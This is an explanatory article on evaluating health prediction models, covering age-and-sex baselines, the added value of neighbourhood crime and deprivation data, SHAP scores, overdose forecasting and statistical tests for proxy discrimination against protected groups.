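Among people in their seventies, age and sex predicted risk only slightly better than guessing, because everyone was of similar age and the researchers calculated the figures for women and men separately. A government could use age to decide which age groups to vaccinate first and lose little accuracy, but a doctor who used it to decide which patients in their seventies most need protection would lose a lot.

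A simpler alternative was almost as good as the full model. It used age, sex, ethnicity, rural or urban residence, and the number of other illnesses (none, one, two, or three or more). Among people under 70, its C-statistic was at most 0.03 below the full model's.

### One blood-smear model, several outcomes

The same model can be far better than age and sex for one outcome and no better for another. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning Analysis of Peripheral Blood Smear for Prediction of Acute Inflammatory States*, trained a deep-learning system on microscope images of blood cells from a hospital in Seoul. They used it to identify both acute conditions and long-term illnesses that doctors had recorded in the previous year. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to age and sex alone. These are the AUROCs for five of the outcomes in patients whom the researchers had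 set aside for testing:

| Outcome | Age and sex | Blood-smear model | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation | 0.55 | 0.90 | below 0.001 |
| Septic shock | 0.60 | 0.82 | below 0.001 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.60 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

For diabetes, age and sex scored higher than the deep-learning model, both here and in a second test set (0.67 against 0.65). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results suggest that the images did no better than age and sex. The images were much more informative about the acute conditions, as would be expected, because inflammation changes the number and appearance of white blood cells within days.

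The deep-learning model did not use age or sex as inputs, so the comparison shows whether blood-cell images or age and sex predict diabetes better on their own. It does not show whether adding the images would improve a prediction that already used age and sex. Testing a third model that combined all three would show this.

### When age and sex predict poorly

A weak demographic baseline can reflect how researchers chose the participants. In *Leveraging point-of-view camera and MediaPipe for objective hyperactivity assessment in preschool ADHD*, Kayış and Gedizlioğlu (2026) filmed 51 children at a Turkish preschool while a teacher told each child a story. A psychiatrist had judged 20 of the children to be at risk of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A model that used the children's movements had an AUROC of 0.83 and was right for 84% of them. A model that used only age and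 sex had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and was right for 59%. Labelling every child as not at risk would have been right for 31 of the 51, or 61%.

Age could hardly have helped identify the children at risk, since every child was between 48 and 60 months old and the average age was almost the same in children at risk and the others. Sex might have helped, since 14 of the 20 children at risk were boys, compared with 15 of the other 31. Flagging every boy would have had a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 52% and an AUROC of 0.61.

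That rule benefits from hindsight, and the difference between the groups could be chance. But it suggests that the 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.58) is partly due to the difficulty of fitting even a small model to so few children. The study gives reasonable evidence that movement was more informative than age and sex among these children. It can't show how well age and sex would predict ADHD across a whole school, where ages vary much more.

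### What a tie means

The Parkinson's study by Shukla and colleagues is the clearest example of similar overall scores hiding real differences. They trained a neural network on voice recordings from 106 people with Parkinson's and 147 without it. On the full dataset, the network had an AUROC of 0.843 and age alone had 0.875, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36). The people with Parkinson's averaged 72 years old and the comparison group 45, so it was easy to tell the groups apart by age.

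The researchers then looked only at the 129 participants aged 60 to 80, among whom the average ages of the two groups being classified were within about a year and a half of each other. The AUROC for age fell to 0.568, but the network still reached 0.787. A new network trained only on this age group reached 0.798. Averaging the original network's predictions with those from age and sex gave 0.924 on the full dataset, higher than either alone. So the voice recordings contained predictive information beyond age and sex.

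Some of the network's remaining success may have come from recognising differences between Canadian and American recordings, since all 62 Canadian participants had Parkinson's. Among Americans aged 60 to 80, a group of only 84 people, its AUROC was 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider their least distorted estimate.

A tie between the model and the age-and-sex rule on the full dataset therefore means that the model's overall score is not evidence that it predicts better than age and sex. The tie does not show that the model relies on age or that its other inputs are useless, because two methods with the same AUROC can flag different people, and a model can be better within an age group even if it is no better across all ages.

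Researchers can also look for a hidden advantage by matching each person who has the disease with someone of similar age and the same sex who does not, so that age and sex no longer separate the two groups. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) applied this method to models that analyze medical images. In some tests, matching on age alone left a small effect, which disappeared when the researchers also matched on sex. They concluded that the models had been using sex as a shortcut.

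A tie can also result from too little data. In the Parkinson's study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.088 in favour of age to 0.032 in favour of the network. Before treating two methods as equivalent, a developer should decide how large a difference would matter to patients and check that the interval excludes it.

If the model still has no useful advantage over the age-and-sex rule at the programme's cut-off and capacity, or within the groups it serves, there is little reason to pay for it. The programme should have evidence that the model is better before choosing it, since the model costs more to run and is harder for patients to question. If both have a net benefit below zero, the programme should use neither.

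Adding age and sex to an existing model shows how much they improve it, not how well they predict on their own. Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models*, studied 1,101 emergency patients in Indianapolis and predicted who would need help with problems such as housing or food. Adding age and gender to a model built from health records barely changed its AUROC, from 0.765 to 0.772 (p = 0.50). Adding them to a model built from a short questionnaire raised its AUROC from 0.580 to 0.640 (p = 0.01).

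Age was clearly related to the outcome, since patients who needed help were on average seven years older than the others. The health records probably already contained much of the information that age provides, through diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, while the questionnaire did not. How much a feature such as age or a neighbourhood crime rate adds to a prediction depends on how much of its information the model's other inputs already contain.

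## Measuring what area data add

The most direct way to test whether a neighbourhood's crime rate improves a model is to fit the model with and without the crime rate and compare the results. However, area-level features can mislead in ways that a patient's blood pressure can't.

### Fitting the model twice

The developer first fits a model to the inputs that the programme would have anyway, such as age, sex, diagnoses and prescriptions, then fits a second model that adds the area-level features. The developer should train both models to predict the same label for the same patients, and tune them with equal effort, because settings that suit 20 inputs may not suit 40. Measuring what the crime rate adds requires a third model that includes deprivation and the other area-level features but leaves out the crime rate. Otherwise the developer may attribute to crime an improvement that came from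 the other features.

The measured improvement also depends on how the developer splits the data. Everyone in a census tract has the same area-level values, so a dozen such values can identify the tract almost as well as its name. A flexible model can then memorise how common the illness was in each tract and do well on test patients from the same tracts. This information is useful to a clinic that still serves those tracts, but it does not help elsewhere. Testing the model on whole tracts left out of training shows how much of the improvement remains in new areas. The area figures should also predate the prediction, because a crime rate averaged over ten years may include offences committed after the model would have scored the patient.

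The comparison should cover discrimination (how well the model ranks people by risk, usually measured by AUROC), calibration and net benefit. Checking calibration separately in high-crime and low-crime areas helps because a model without the crime rate could underestimate risk in one and overestimate it in the other.

Each difference needs a confidence interval. Suppose both models flag 1,000 people, and the model with area data finds 168 cases while the other finds 160. Eight more cases may justify matching addresses to crime records, if the gain isn't due to chance. But if the model with area data finds 30 cases that the other misses, and misses 22 that the other finds, the 95% confidence interval for the number of extra cases runs from about −6 to 22, so the area data may have added nothing.

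Researchers usually bootstrap to get a 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC or net benefit between two models. They draw people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. They calculate the difference between the models in that sample, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the differences. Both models must be tested on the same sample each time, because much of the random variation in a sample affects them equally. If neighbours resemble each other in ways the models miss, drawing whole areas gives a more accurate interval than drawing individuals.

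The developer should then compare both models again in a new place, since the smaller one may transfer better. Police forces record crime differently, and even the scale of a feature can change. In the Florida study of HIV risk, Liu and colleagues rescaled each area measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a health system elsewhere rescaled its own crime rates the same way, its average neighbourhood would score 0 even if it had twice as much crime as Florida's.

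### What SHAP scores measure

Feature-importance scores are a tempting shortcut because they require only one model. A popular kind is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. For each person, SHAP takes the difference between that person's score and the average score, and divides it among the features. Feature i receives

φᵢ = the average, over all orders of the features, of v(S and i) − v(S)

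Here S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's expected score given only the features in S. Researchers then rank the features by the average absolute value of their shares across everyone.

The SHAP formula does not include the outcome, so it measures how much a feature moves the model's scores, whether or not this makes them more accurate. If a model has overfitted to a useless feature, that feature will still have a nonzero SHAP value.

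Overlap between features causes a second problem. Suppose half of all patients live in areas that are both deprived and high in crime, and have a risk of 8%. The other half live in areas that are neither, and have a risk of 4%. A model could start from 4% and add two percentage points for deprivation and two for crime. For a patient in the first group, learning either fact raises the expected score from the average of 6% to 8%, and learning the other then adds nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders of learning these facts and gives each feature one point, so they tie. But if the developer removes crime and refits the model, it adds four points for deprivation and every patient's score stays the same, so crime added nothing to the predictions despite its high SHAP score.

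A feature with a low SHAP rank may still be useful. If six crime rates overlap, SHAP may split among them the credit that one would have received alone, leaving each with a small share. Averaging across everyone also hides features that strongly affect predictions for only a few people. In the Florida study, 4.5% of the women with HIV had a recorded cocaine use disorder, compared with 0.5% of the others. This diagnosis ranked high when the researchers ordered features by their largest effect on the prediction for any one woman, but it was not in the top 20 by average effect.

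### HIV risk among women in Florida

Liu and colleagues wanted to help doctors decide which women to offer pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Women account for about a fifth of new HIV diagnoses in the United States but only 7% of PrEP users. Doctors often underestimate women's risk, and official guidelines rely partly on a woman knowing her partner's risk.

The researchers used records from 13 health systems in Florida, one in Georgia and one in Alabama. They compared 1,458 women who had a new HIV diagnosis with 33,155 randomly chosen women who had none. The model predicted on 1 January whether a woman would be diagnosed within the year.

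Its inputs included age, race and ethnicity, clinical factors that experts had selected (such as sexually transmitted infections and drug use), and any other diagnosis that more than 3% of the women had. The area data covered deprivation, several crime rates, walkability, access to food and social capital, as well as county figures for HIV, income and housing. The best of the methods they tried was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These are its AUROCs with different inputs, measured on the 30% of women set aside for testing:

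| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.893 |
| Demographics, selected clinical factors and area data | 0.872 |
| Demographics and selected clinical factors | 0.858 |
| Other common diagnoses only | 0.805 |
| Demographics only | 0.774 |
| Area data only | 0.744 |

On their own, the area data predicted HIV almost as well as the demographics did. Adding them to the demographics and selected clinical factors raised the AUROC by only 0.014, which suggests that those variables already contained most of the area data's predictive information. The demographics-only model is also a stronger baseline than an age-and-sex rule because it includes race, and Black women made up 62.6% of the women with HIV but 23.8% of those without it.

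The 0.014 is the best available estimate of the gain, but it is shaky. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues describe a marginal rise from 0.867 to 0.872 that is not statistically significant (p = 0.982). In their results, though, 0.867 is the AUROC of a different method, a penalised regression that used all the inputs, and the p-value is for the comparison between the first two rows of the table. The p-value looks wrong even for that comparison, because a value so close to 1 normally means that two AUROCs are almost identical, and these differ by 0.021. The paper's table of participants also has errors, including age groups that add up to 3,569 women with HIV. The test set has only about 440 cases, so a difference of 0.014 is weak evidence of a gain, at least until the researchers have resolved these problems.

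The study also gives no result for a model with all the clinical data and no area data, so the gain from adding area data to a full medical record is unknown. That gain would be smaller than 0.014 if the extra diagnoses also overlap with the area data. Nor did the study test a model with only the crime rates removed.

The evidence for crime as a predictor is therefore its SHAP score. Of the 20 features with the highest average SHAP scores, 11 were social, including the local rate of sex offences. Liu and colleagues name crime as an important predictor, but caution that none of these features necessarily causes infection. Before fitting the models, they dropped one feature from every pair with a correlation above 0.80, and most of the dropped features were area measures. The sex-offence rate's rank may therefore partly reflect a correlated feature that was dropped.

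Liu and colleagues report calibration only for the full model. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a diagnosis, 0 for none). Recalibration improved the score from 0.08 to 0.03. Giving every woman the average risk of 4.2% would have scored 0.04, so the model's original risk estimates were less accurate than the average alone, although it ranked the women well by risk.

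The researchers acknowledge that even the recalibrated risks are too high for real clinics, because HIV was far more common in their sample than among women in general. When the model flagged 20% of the sample, its sensitivity was 83%, its specificity was 82% and about one flagged woman in six had HIV. If one woman in 1,000 were diagnosed each year, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one flagged woman in 220 would be diagnosed. The paper gives no such figures for a model without area data, so it doesn't show whether area data would change whom doctors talk to about PrEP.

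The researchers also tested the model without race and ethnicity but with the area data. With race and ethnicity included, the AUROC was 0.857 among White women, 0.854 among Black women and 0.793 among Hispanic women. Without them, it fell slightly among Black women, to 0.847, and rose in the other groups. Liu and colleagues describe this as more equitable performance, but they kept race in the final model because they feared that removing it could mask the effects of structural inequality.

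All three AUROCs with race are lower than the overall 0.893. The overall figure also includes pairs of women from different groups, such as a Black woman with HIV and a White woman without it. A model that uses race can rank many of these pairs correctly without being better at identifying which Black women, or which White women, are at risk.

Liu and colleagues also argue for area data on grounds other than accuracy. HIV carries a stigma, and a woman may feel judged if a doctor says that her sexual or medical history has put her at risk. Mentioning conditions in her community as well could give the doctor a "less judgmental" way to start the conversation. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and some women may find it just as insulting to hear that their neighbourhood makes them a risk. A doctor who talks about local crime would also mislead a woman whose score is high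 mainly because of her own diagnoses.

The study had no external validation, so a health system outside these networks would need to repeat the comparison on its own patients before paying for area data.

### Anxiety in children, and chronic illness in adults

Lee, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine and deep learning models for pediatric anxiety classification*, ran a fuller comparison with and without area data. They used records from Cincinnati Children's Hospital to identify patients aged 2 to 21 about to receive their first diagnosis of an anxiety disorder. They matched each with a patient of the same sex and nearly the same age who had no such diagnosis. The models could not use records from the 30 days before the diagnosis, which might have included the visits that led to it.

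The researchers fitted nine types of model at each year of age, first with the medical records alone and then with 17 measures of the child's census tract, updated whenever the family's recorded address changed. XGBoost used one month of records, while two neural networks called Dipole and RETAIN used the child's whole history. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model and age | Records only | Records and area data |
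|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, age 8 | 0.817 | 0.816 |
| Dipole, age 8 | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| Dipole, age 11 | 0.842 | 0.856 |
| Dipole, age 17 | 0.819 | 0.813 |
| RETAIN, age 2 | 0.833 | 0.765 |

Adding area data produced no consistent gain in these results. Nine types of model and 20 ages make 180 comparisons, so chance alone would produce some rises and falls. The large fall at age 2 looks like overfitting, because that group had only 930 children, about 600 of them in the training set.

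The paper's confidence intervals make these differences look more certain than they are. For the 930 two-year-olds, it gives an interval of 0.0026 for RETAIN's PPV, although the test set contained fewer than 200 children. Ordinary sampling error would be about 0.08 in either direction. The paper used 1,000 bootstrap samples, and dividing 0.08 by the square root of 1,000 gives almost exactly the published figure. The researchers therefore seem to have measured how precisely they knew the average of their bootstrap samples, which is little guide to how much the results would vary with different children.

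Lee and colleagues suggest that neighbourhoods affect anxiety slowly, over years, and that medical records already contain related information, such as race, family history and patterns of visits. Their design may also have disadvantaged the area data, because they chose the models' settings using the medical records alone and had to assume that families stayed at the same address between visits. The study is good evidence that adding area data to a detailed medical record does not automatically improve predictions, but weaker evidence that it never could.

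A much larger American study, described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways to Measure*, seems to point the other way. Researchers linked the records of more than 2.8 million primary care patients to census data and compared eight area measures of social risk with three measures of the patient's own social and economic position. People in the most deprived areas were in some cases more than twice as likely to have high blood pressure, diabetes or chronic kidney disease as people in the least deprived areas. The area measures predicted these three conditions better than the patient's own income or education did.

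The two findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. The census study adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and urban or rural residence, but it did not test whether deprivation improves a prediction that already uses blood pressure, weight and past diagnoses. Area data are likely to be most useful when the medical record contains little information, as it does for a new patient, or when a government is dividing money between clinics.

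The results also depended on the outcome. Education and household poverty predicted death better than any of the eight area measures, so a programme to prevent deaths has good reason to ask patients about their own circumstances. The area measures were less accurate in small towns and rural areas. The study examined social risk in general, and it does not show what a crime rate would add.

### Forecasting for places

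A health department deciding where to send outreach workers needs predictions about places. Area-level features suit this task because they describe the places themselves, so the department doesn't have to assume that individual residents resemble the neighbourhood average.

An early model of this kind, *CASTNet* (Ertugrul, Lin and Taskaya-Temizel, 2019), relied heavily on crime data to forecast the number of opioid overdoses in each neighbourhood one week ahead. The Chicago data covered 573,207 crimes and 1,468 overdose deaths from August 2015 to August 2018. The Cincinnati data covered 75,779 crimes and 5,401 ambulance responses to overdoses over a slightly shorter period. The neural network used census data, past overdoses and weekly counts of each type of crime, and learned which groups of neighbourhoods helped to forecast overdoses elsewhere.

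The network's mean absolute error, the average gap between the forecast and the actual count, was 0.139 in Chicago and 0.452 in Cincinnati. These errors were 17% and 6% lower than those of the best competing neural networks. Ertugrul and colleagues then removed six parts of their model one at a time, including the census data, but they did not test it without the crime counts. Their results support the network's design but don't show whether crime data improved the forecasts.

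The size of the network's weights is only weak evidence of how much a feature adds because, as with SHAP scores, a feature can have a large weight even if other features could replace it. Among the features of the neighbourhood itself, drug offences and assaults had the largest weights in Chicago, while past overdoses had the largest in Cincinnati. Recorded drug offences partly reflect where police look for them.

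Mean absolute error is a poor guide when most counts are zero. The Chicago data contain at most 0.2 deaths per neighbourhood per week, so forecasting no deaths anywhere would give an error of about 0.2 in a typical week. That is lower than the 0.233 error of the study's historical-average baseline, but that forecast would not help anyone decide where to send people.

Newer work directly measures how well a model chooses places. For example, *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (2025) forecasts the next year's overdose deaths in the census tracts of Massachusetts and the Chicago area, using features such as recent deaths in nearby tracts and measures of social vulnerability. It measures best possible reach, which is the number of deaths in the tracts the model chose divided by the number in an equal number of tracts chosen with perfect hindsight.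 If the 100 tracts with the most deaths had 400 deaths and the model's 100 tracts had 240, its reach would be 60%.

In Massachusetts and the Chicago area, averaging each census tract's overdose deaths over the previous four years has predicted future deaths about as well as the best complex models. Any claim that crime data improve an overdose forecast should therefore include a comparison with this average.

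A model in Rhode Island combined past overdose deaths with ambulance calls, prescriptions, census data and information about land use and local services. Between July 2020 and June 2021, the fifth of neighbourhoods that it ranked highest had 44% of the state's overdose deaths, compared with 36% for a fifth chosen mainly by past deaths. The neighbourhoods were smaller than census tracts, and many had only one death or none in several years, which may explain why past deaths were a weaker guide. *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers* describes an online dashboard that gave outreach organisations these forecasts to help them decide where to distribute naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

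The places at highest risk also change. Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) found in *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services* that the Rhode Island model always rated 7.9% of neighbourhoods as high-risk and rarely or never gave that rating to 73.4%. The other 18.7% were rated high-risk in several periods but not all, so if nobody updated the list of high-risk neighbourhoods, help would gradually go to the wrong places.

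Accurate forecasts prevent overdoses only if the help that follows them works. To test this, researchers randomly assigned Rhode Island's 39 cities and towns either to receive the forecasts or to carry on as before. The team presented its findings in April 2026, but NDARC's announcement of the talk, *Neighbourhood-level forecasting to predict and prevent overdose deaths* (2026), contains no figures.

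A forecast that works well for places can still be a poor guide to individuals. If Rhode Island's neighbourhoods had equal populations, people in the flagged fifth of neighbourhoods would have had about 2.2 times the average risk of a fatal overdose. But the state had only about 34 overdose deaths per 100,000 residents in 2020, so even in the flagged neighbourhoods fewer than one resident in 1,000 would die of an overdose in a year. The higher risk is a good reason to send naloxone to those neighbourhoods, but living in one gives a doctor very little reason to treat a particular resident as a likely overdose patient.

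## Testing whether a crime rate stands in for a protected group

A crime rate can improve a model's predictions for two reasons. Crime, or something else about the area, may affect the health of everyone who lives there. Or one group may have a higher risk wherever its members live, and the crime rate may predict illness only because many of them live in high-crime areas. Both explanations can produce the same figures for each area, so a developer needs information about group membership to tell them apart.

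### Two worlds with the same area figures

In an invented population of 10,000 adults, 200 develop an illness within a year. Group A has 6,500 members, and group B, a protected group, has 3,500. High-crime areas have 3,000 residents, 2,100 from B and 900 from A. The other 7,000 adults include 1,400 from B and 5,600 from A. The one-year risk of illness is 3% in high-crime areas and 1.57% elsewhere.

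In world one, risk depends only on the area. In world two, it depends only on the group and is 3.86% for B and 1% for A, wherever they live. A model that uses only the crime rate gives the same scores in both worlds:

| People | Number | Score | Cases in world one | Cases in world two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, high-crime areas | 2,100 | 3% | 63 (3%) | 81 (3.86%) |
| A, high-crime areas | 900 | 3% | 27 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
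| B, elsewhere | 1,400 | 1.57% | 22 (1.57%) | 54 (3.86%) |
| A, elsewhere | 5,600 | 1.57% | 88 (1.57%) | 56 (1%) |

Both worlds have 90 cases in high-crime areas and 110 elsewhere. The model therefore has the same AUROC in each (0.58) and is perfectly calibrated in both kinds of area. But every score matches the person's true risk in world one, and none does in world two. In world two, the score is three times the true risk for members of A in high-crime areas and less than half the true risk for members of B elsewhere. A programme with a cut-off of 2% would flag the 900 people from A in high-crime areas, whose risk is only 1%, and miss the 1,400 people from B elsewhere, who have more than a quarter of all the cases.

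### Competing definitions

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) shows that people disagree about what proxy discrimination is, though nearly everyone condemns it. Some definitions depend on correlations, others on causes or intentions, and they classify the two worlds differently.

The broadest definition counts any feature that correlates with a protected group as a proxy. Tschantz finds this definition in an article by Kirkpatrick and in the remarks of the writer Cathy O'Neil, who called zip code a proxy for race "in our segregated society". By this definition, the crime rate is a proxy in both worlds. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant is also a proxy, because it correlates with race. But a doctor who uses that test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is measuring the cause of the disease, and Tschantz finds it odd to call this proxy discrimination, however strongly the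 test correlates with race.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because it harms that group. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group campaigning for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would predict claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it would be a proxy for genetic information. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even though the higher prices would fall mostly on Black customers, because membership would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

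By this definition, the crime rate is a proxy for group B in world two but not in world one. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve uses a stricter definition, which counts a feature as a proxy only if its link with the group is the sole reason it predicts the outcome. A feature that predicts partly because of the group and partly for other reasons is therefore a proxy under the first definition but not under the Federal Reserve's.

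Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxies by cause and effect. A proxy is a variable that group membership affects and that the analyst has chosen to label as a proxy. A model is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

R is the score, P is the proxy, and do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The crime-only model fails this condition in both worlds because changing the crime rate on a person's record changes the score. Removing the crime rate would satisfy the condition only if crime did not also affect another input, such as the number of visits for injuries.

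Deciding whether to call a variable a proxy requires a moral judgement. Kilbertus and colleagues contrast proxies with "resolving" variables, which group membership affects in a way that the analyst accepts as fair. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. An analyst who thinks applicants chose their departments freely will call department choice resolving. That label is harder to justify for neighbourhood if landlords or lenders have kept a group out of other places.

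The last definition depends on intent. Tschantz reads the legal scholar Deborah Hellman as using it when she describes proxy discrimination as selecting one group "in order to reach another group". The classic case is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black districts. Prince and Schwarcz treat such cases as one kind of proxy discrimination but argue that a firm can also discriminate by proxy without knowing it. Grimmelmann and Westreich have pointed out a problem with requiring intent: if a firm is responsible only for what it knows about its model, it has a reason not to examine the model.

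| What makes it proxy discrimination | Who holds this view | World one: only area matters | World two: only group matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the group | O'Neil and Kirkpatrick, as Tschantz reads them | Yes | Yes |
| The feature is useful at least partly because of the group | Prince and Schwarcz | No | Yes |
| The group affects the score through a variable labelled a proxy | Kilbertus and colleagues | Yes, if the analyst labels the crime rate a proxy | Yes, if the analyst labels the crime rate a proxy |
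| Someone uses the feature to reach the group | Hellman, as Tschantz reads the definition | Depends on the developer's aim | Depends on the developer's aim |

European courts have a related idea, a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of pregnancy, which is linked to sex in this way. Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the most useful starting point for someone building a health model, because it is the only one in the table that distinguishes the two worlds using data a developer could have.

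### Predicting the group from the crime rate

A developer can begin by measuring how much the crime rate reveals about group membership. In the example, B makes up 70% of people in high-crime areas, 20% of people elsewhere and 35% of the whole population. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, suggests comparing the odds of membership in an area with the odds in the whole population. The ratio is called a Bayes factor:

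(0.70/0.30) / (0.35/0.65) = 4.3

This means members of B are 4.3 times as likely as members of A to live in a high-crime area. The corresponding ratio for Black and white people in England's highest-crime neighbourhoods is only about 2. In an American city where half of patients were Black, a census tract that was 99% Black would have a Bayes factor of 99.

A fixed percentage would treat small groups differently. If a developer called a feature a proxy only when it identified an area where at least 95% of people belonged to the group, the Bayes factor would have to reach 19 for a group that made up half the population, but about 614 for one that made up 3%. Sharma therefore keeps the Bayes factor constant and calculates the percentage for each group. If k is the chosen factor and π is the group's share of the population,

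threshold = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

For group B, a factor of 3 gives a threshold of 62%, so the 70% in high-crime areas would count as a warning. A factor of 10 gives a threshold of 84%, so the crime rate would pass. Sharma suggests choosing the factor k partly based on features that organisations have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores in lending. This is practical, but the threshold will be too lenient if those features are strong proxies.

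The test uses the most revealing value of a feature because an average can hide it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people live in areas where everyone belongs to B, and the only feature is whether someone lives in one of those areas. Its correlation with group membership is just 0.14, yet anyone who knows its value can be certain that those 100 people belong to B. Very small areas can seem revealing by chance. If the developer divided the population at random into 2,000 areas of five people, about ten would consist entirely of members of B. The areas must therefore be large enough to give reliable percentages, and the developer must allow for having checked many of them.

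This test gives the same result in both worlds, because the same people live in the same places in both. A high Bayes factor shows that the crime rate could act as a proxy for the group, but not that this is why it predicts illness.

### Adding the group to the model

To find out whether it does, the developer fits one model with the crime rate alone and another with the crime rate and the group, then compares the weight on the crime rate. According to Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Pope and Sydnor used this approach in 2011 on models for profiling job seekers. In a simple linear model, the two weights have an exact relationship:

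weight without group = weight with group + (g × d)

Here g is the difference in risk between B and A among people in the same kind of area, and d is the difference in B's share of residents between high-crime areas and elsewhere, which is 0.70 − 0.20, or 0.5. In percentage points, the two worlds give

world one: 1.43 = 1.43 + (0 × 0.5)

world two: 1.43 = 0 + (2.86 × 0.5)

Adding the group to the model leaves the crime rate's weight unchanged in world one and reduces it to zero in world two. Most real cases will fall in between. If members of B had a risk one percentage point higher than members of A in the same kind of area, 0.5 of the 1.43 points would come from the group and 0.93 from the area. That would be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but not under the Federal Reserve's version.

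The developer can also run the test by breaking the link between area and group. The developer gives each person a statistical weight so that B makes up 35% of both kinds of area, then recalculates the risks. In world one the risks remain 3% and 1.57%, but in world two both become 2%.

The developer needs enough cases to measure the change. In world two, the 95% confidence interval for the crime rate's weight after adding the group would run from about −0.8 to 0.8 points. With only 1,000 adults and 20 cases, it would run from about −2.4 to 2.4 points, so the data would be compatible with both worlds. Finding no proxy effect in a small sample is therefore not evidence that there is none. Huang and Hooker recommend deciding in advance how large an effect is tolerable and allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information.

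Strong segregation makes the test less informative, because the evidence comes from people who live where their group is rare. If a high-crime district had 3,000 patients and 99% belonged to group B, only 30 would belong to group A. Those 30 would probably have about one case if their risk were 3% and none if it were 1%. A difference of one case is too small to tell the two risks apart, so the test may fail where crime rates predict race best.

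This comparison is safer with an ordinary regression, even if the model under test is more flexible. Tschantz warns that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, tends to split the weight between two features that carry the same information. If the crime rate and the group coincided perfectly, adding the group would halve the crime rate's weight, whichever was the real cause. Lasso regression, another penalised method, might drop either one.

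Auditors who don't have outcomes sometimes make the same comparison using the prices or scores that a model produces. Huang and Hooker show that the standard formula then overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the two regressions. It treats their estimates as independent, but the estimates rise and fall together because both regressions use the same prices. Using the standard formula, they found no proxy discrimination in quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. Using the corrected formula, they found a statistically significant change in the weight for all 34, and for 16 the change also exceeded their size threshold. They had only zip-code data and inferred race, so they present the result as an illustration of the method, not a verdict on any insurer.

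A test of scores can't replace a test of outcomes. In world two, the crime-only model's scores depend only on the crime rate, so adding the group to a regression of those scores would leave the crime rate's weight unchanged. An auditor who relied on that regression would miss that the crime rate predicts illness only because of the group.

These tests require knowing which group each person belongs to. Where race is missing from the records, analysts often infer it from surnames and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that audits based on inferred race can hide real disparities or create false ones. Suppose that in world two the inferred group is wrong for a random fifth of the people in each group. Among those labelled B, the risk would appear to be 3.6% in high-crime areas and 2.4% elsewhere, and among those labelled A it would appear to be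 2.1% and 1.2%. The crime rate would seem to predict illness within each group, although the area has no effect. Inferring race from addresses adds another problem, because the inferred group then partly repeats the information in the crime rate.

### Comparing risk within each group

A single weight averages the effect of the crime rate over both groups, even though the effect may be strong in one and absent or reversed in the other. The developer should therefore also tabulate the observed risk for each group in each kind of area, as in the table of the two worlds.

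Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, give an invented example in which 20% of women and 20% of men have high incomes overall. But in one employment sector the figures are 31% of women and 9% of men, and in the other they are 5% and 29%. Groups can also differ considerably overall while differing little or not at all within each sector. Statisticians call both patterns Simpson's paradox. A crime rate whose average weight is zero could similarly raise predicted risk in one group and lower it in another, so the developer should not dismiss it because of that average.

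A feature can also mean different things for different groups. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which racially biased teachers write weaker recommendation letters for some college applicants. Only an algorithm with access to race can detect that these students later get better grades than their letters suggest. Similarly, the same rate of recorded drug offences could reflect heavy policing in one group's neighbourhoods and heavy drug use in another's, and a developer who never looks at race can't discover that it corresponds to different risks.

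### Asking what causes the pattern

Even a complete table can fit several causal explanations. The table for world one would look the same if violence made people ill through stress, if high-crime areas also had polluted air, or if people with early symptoms lost income and moved to cheaper districts with high crime. In world two, group B might have a higher risk because of inherited differences, worse treatment or more dangerous jobs. Its risk might also only appear higher because doctors test its members more often, which would be a form of label bias.

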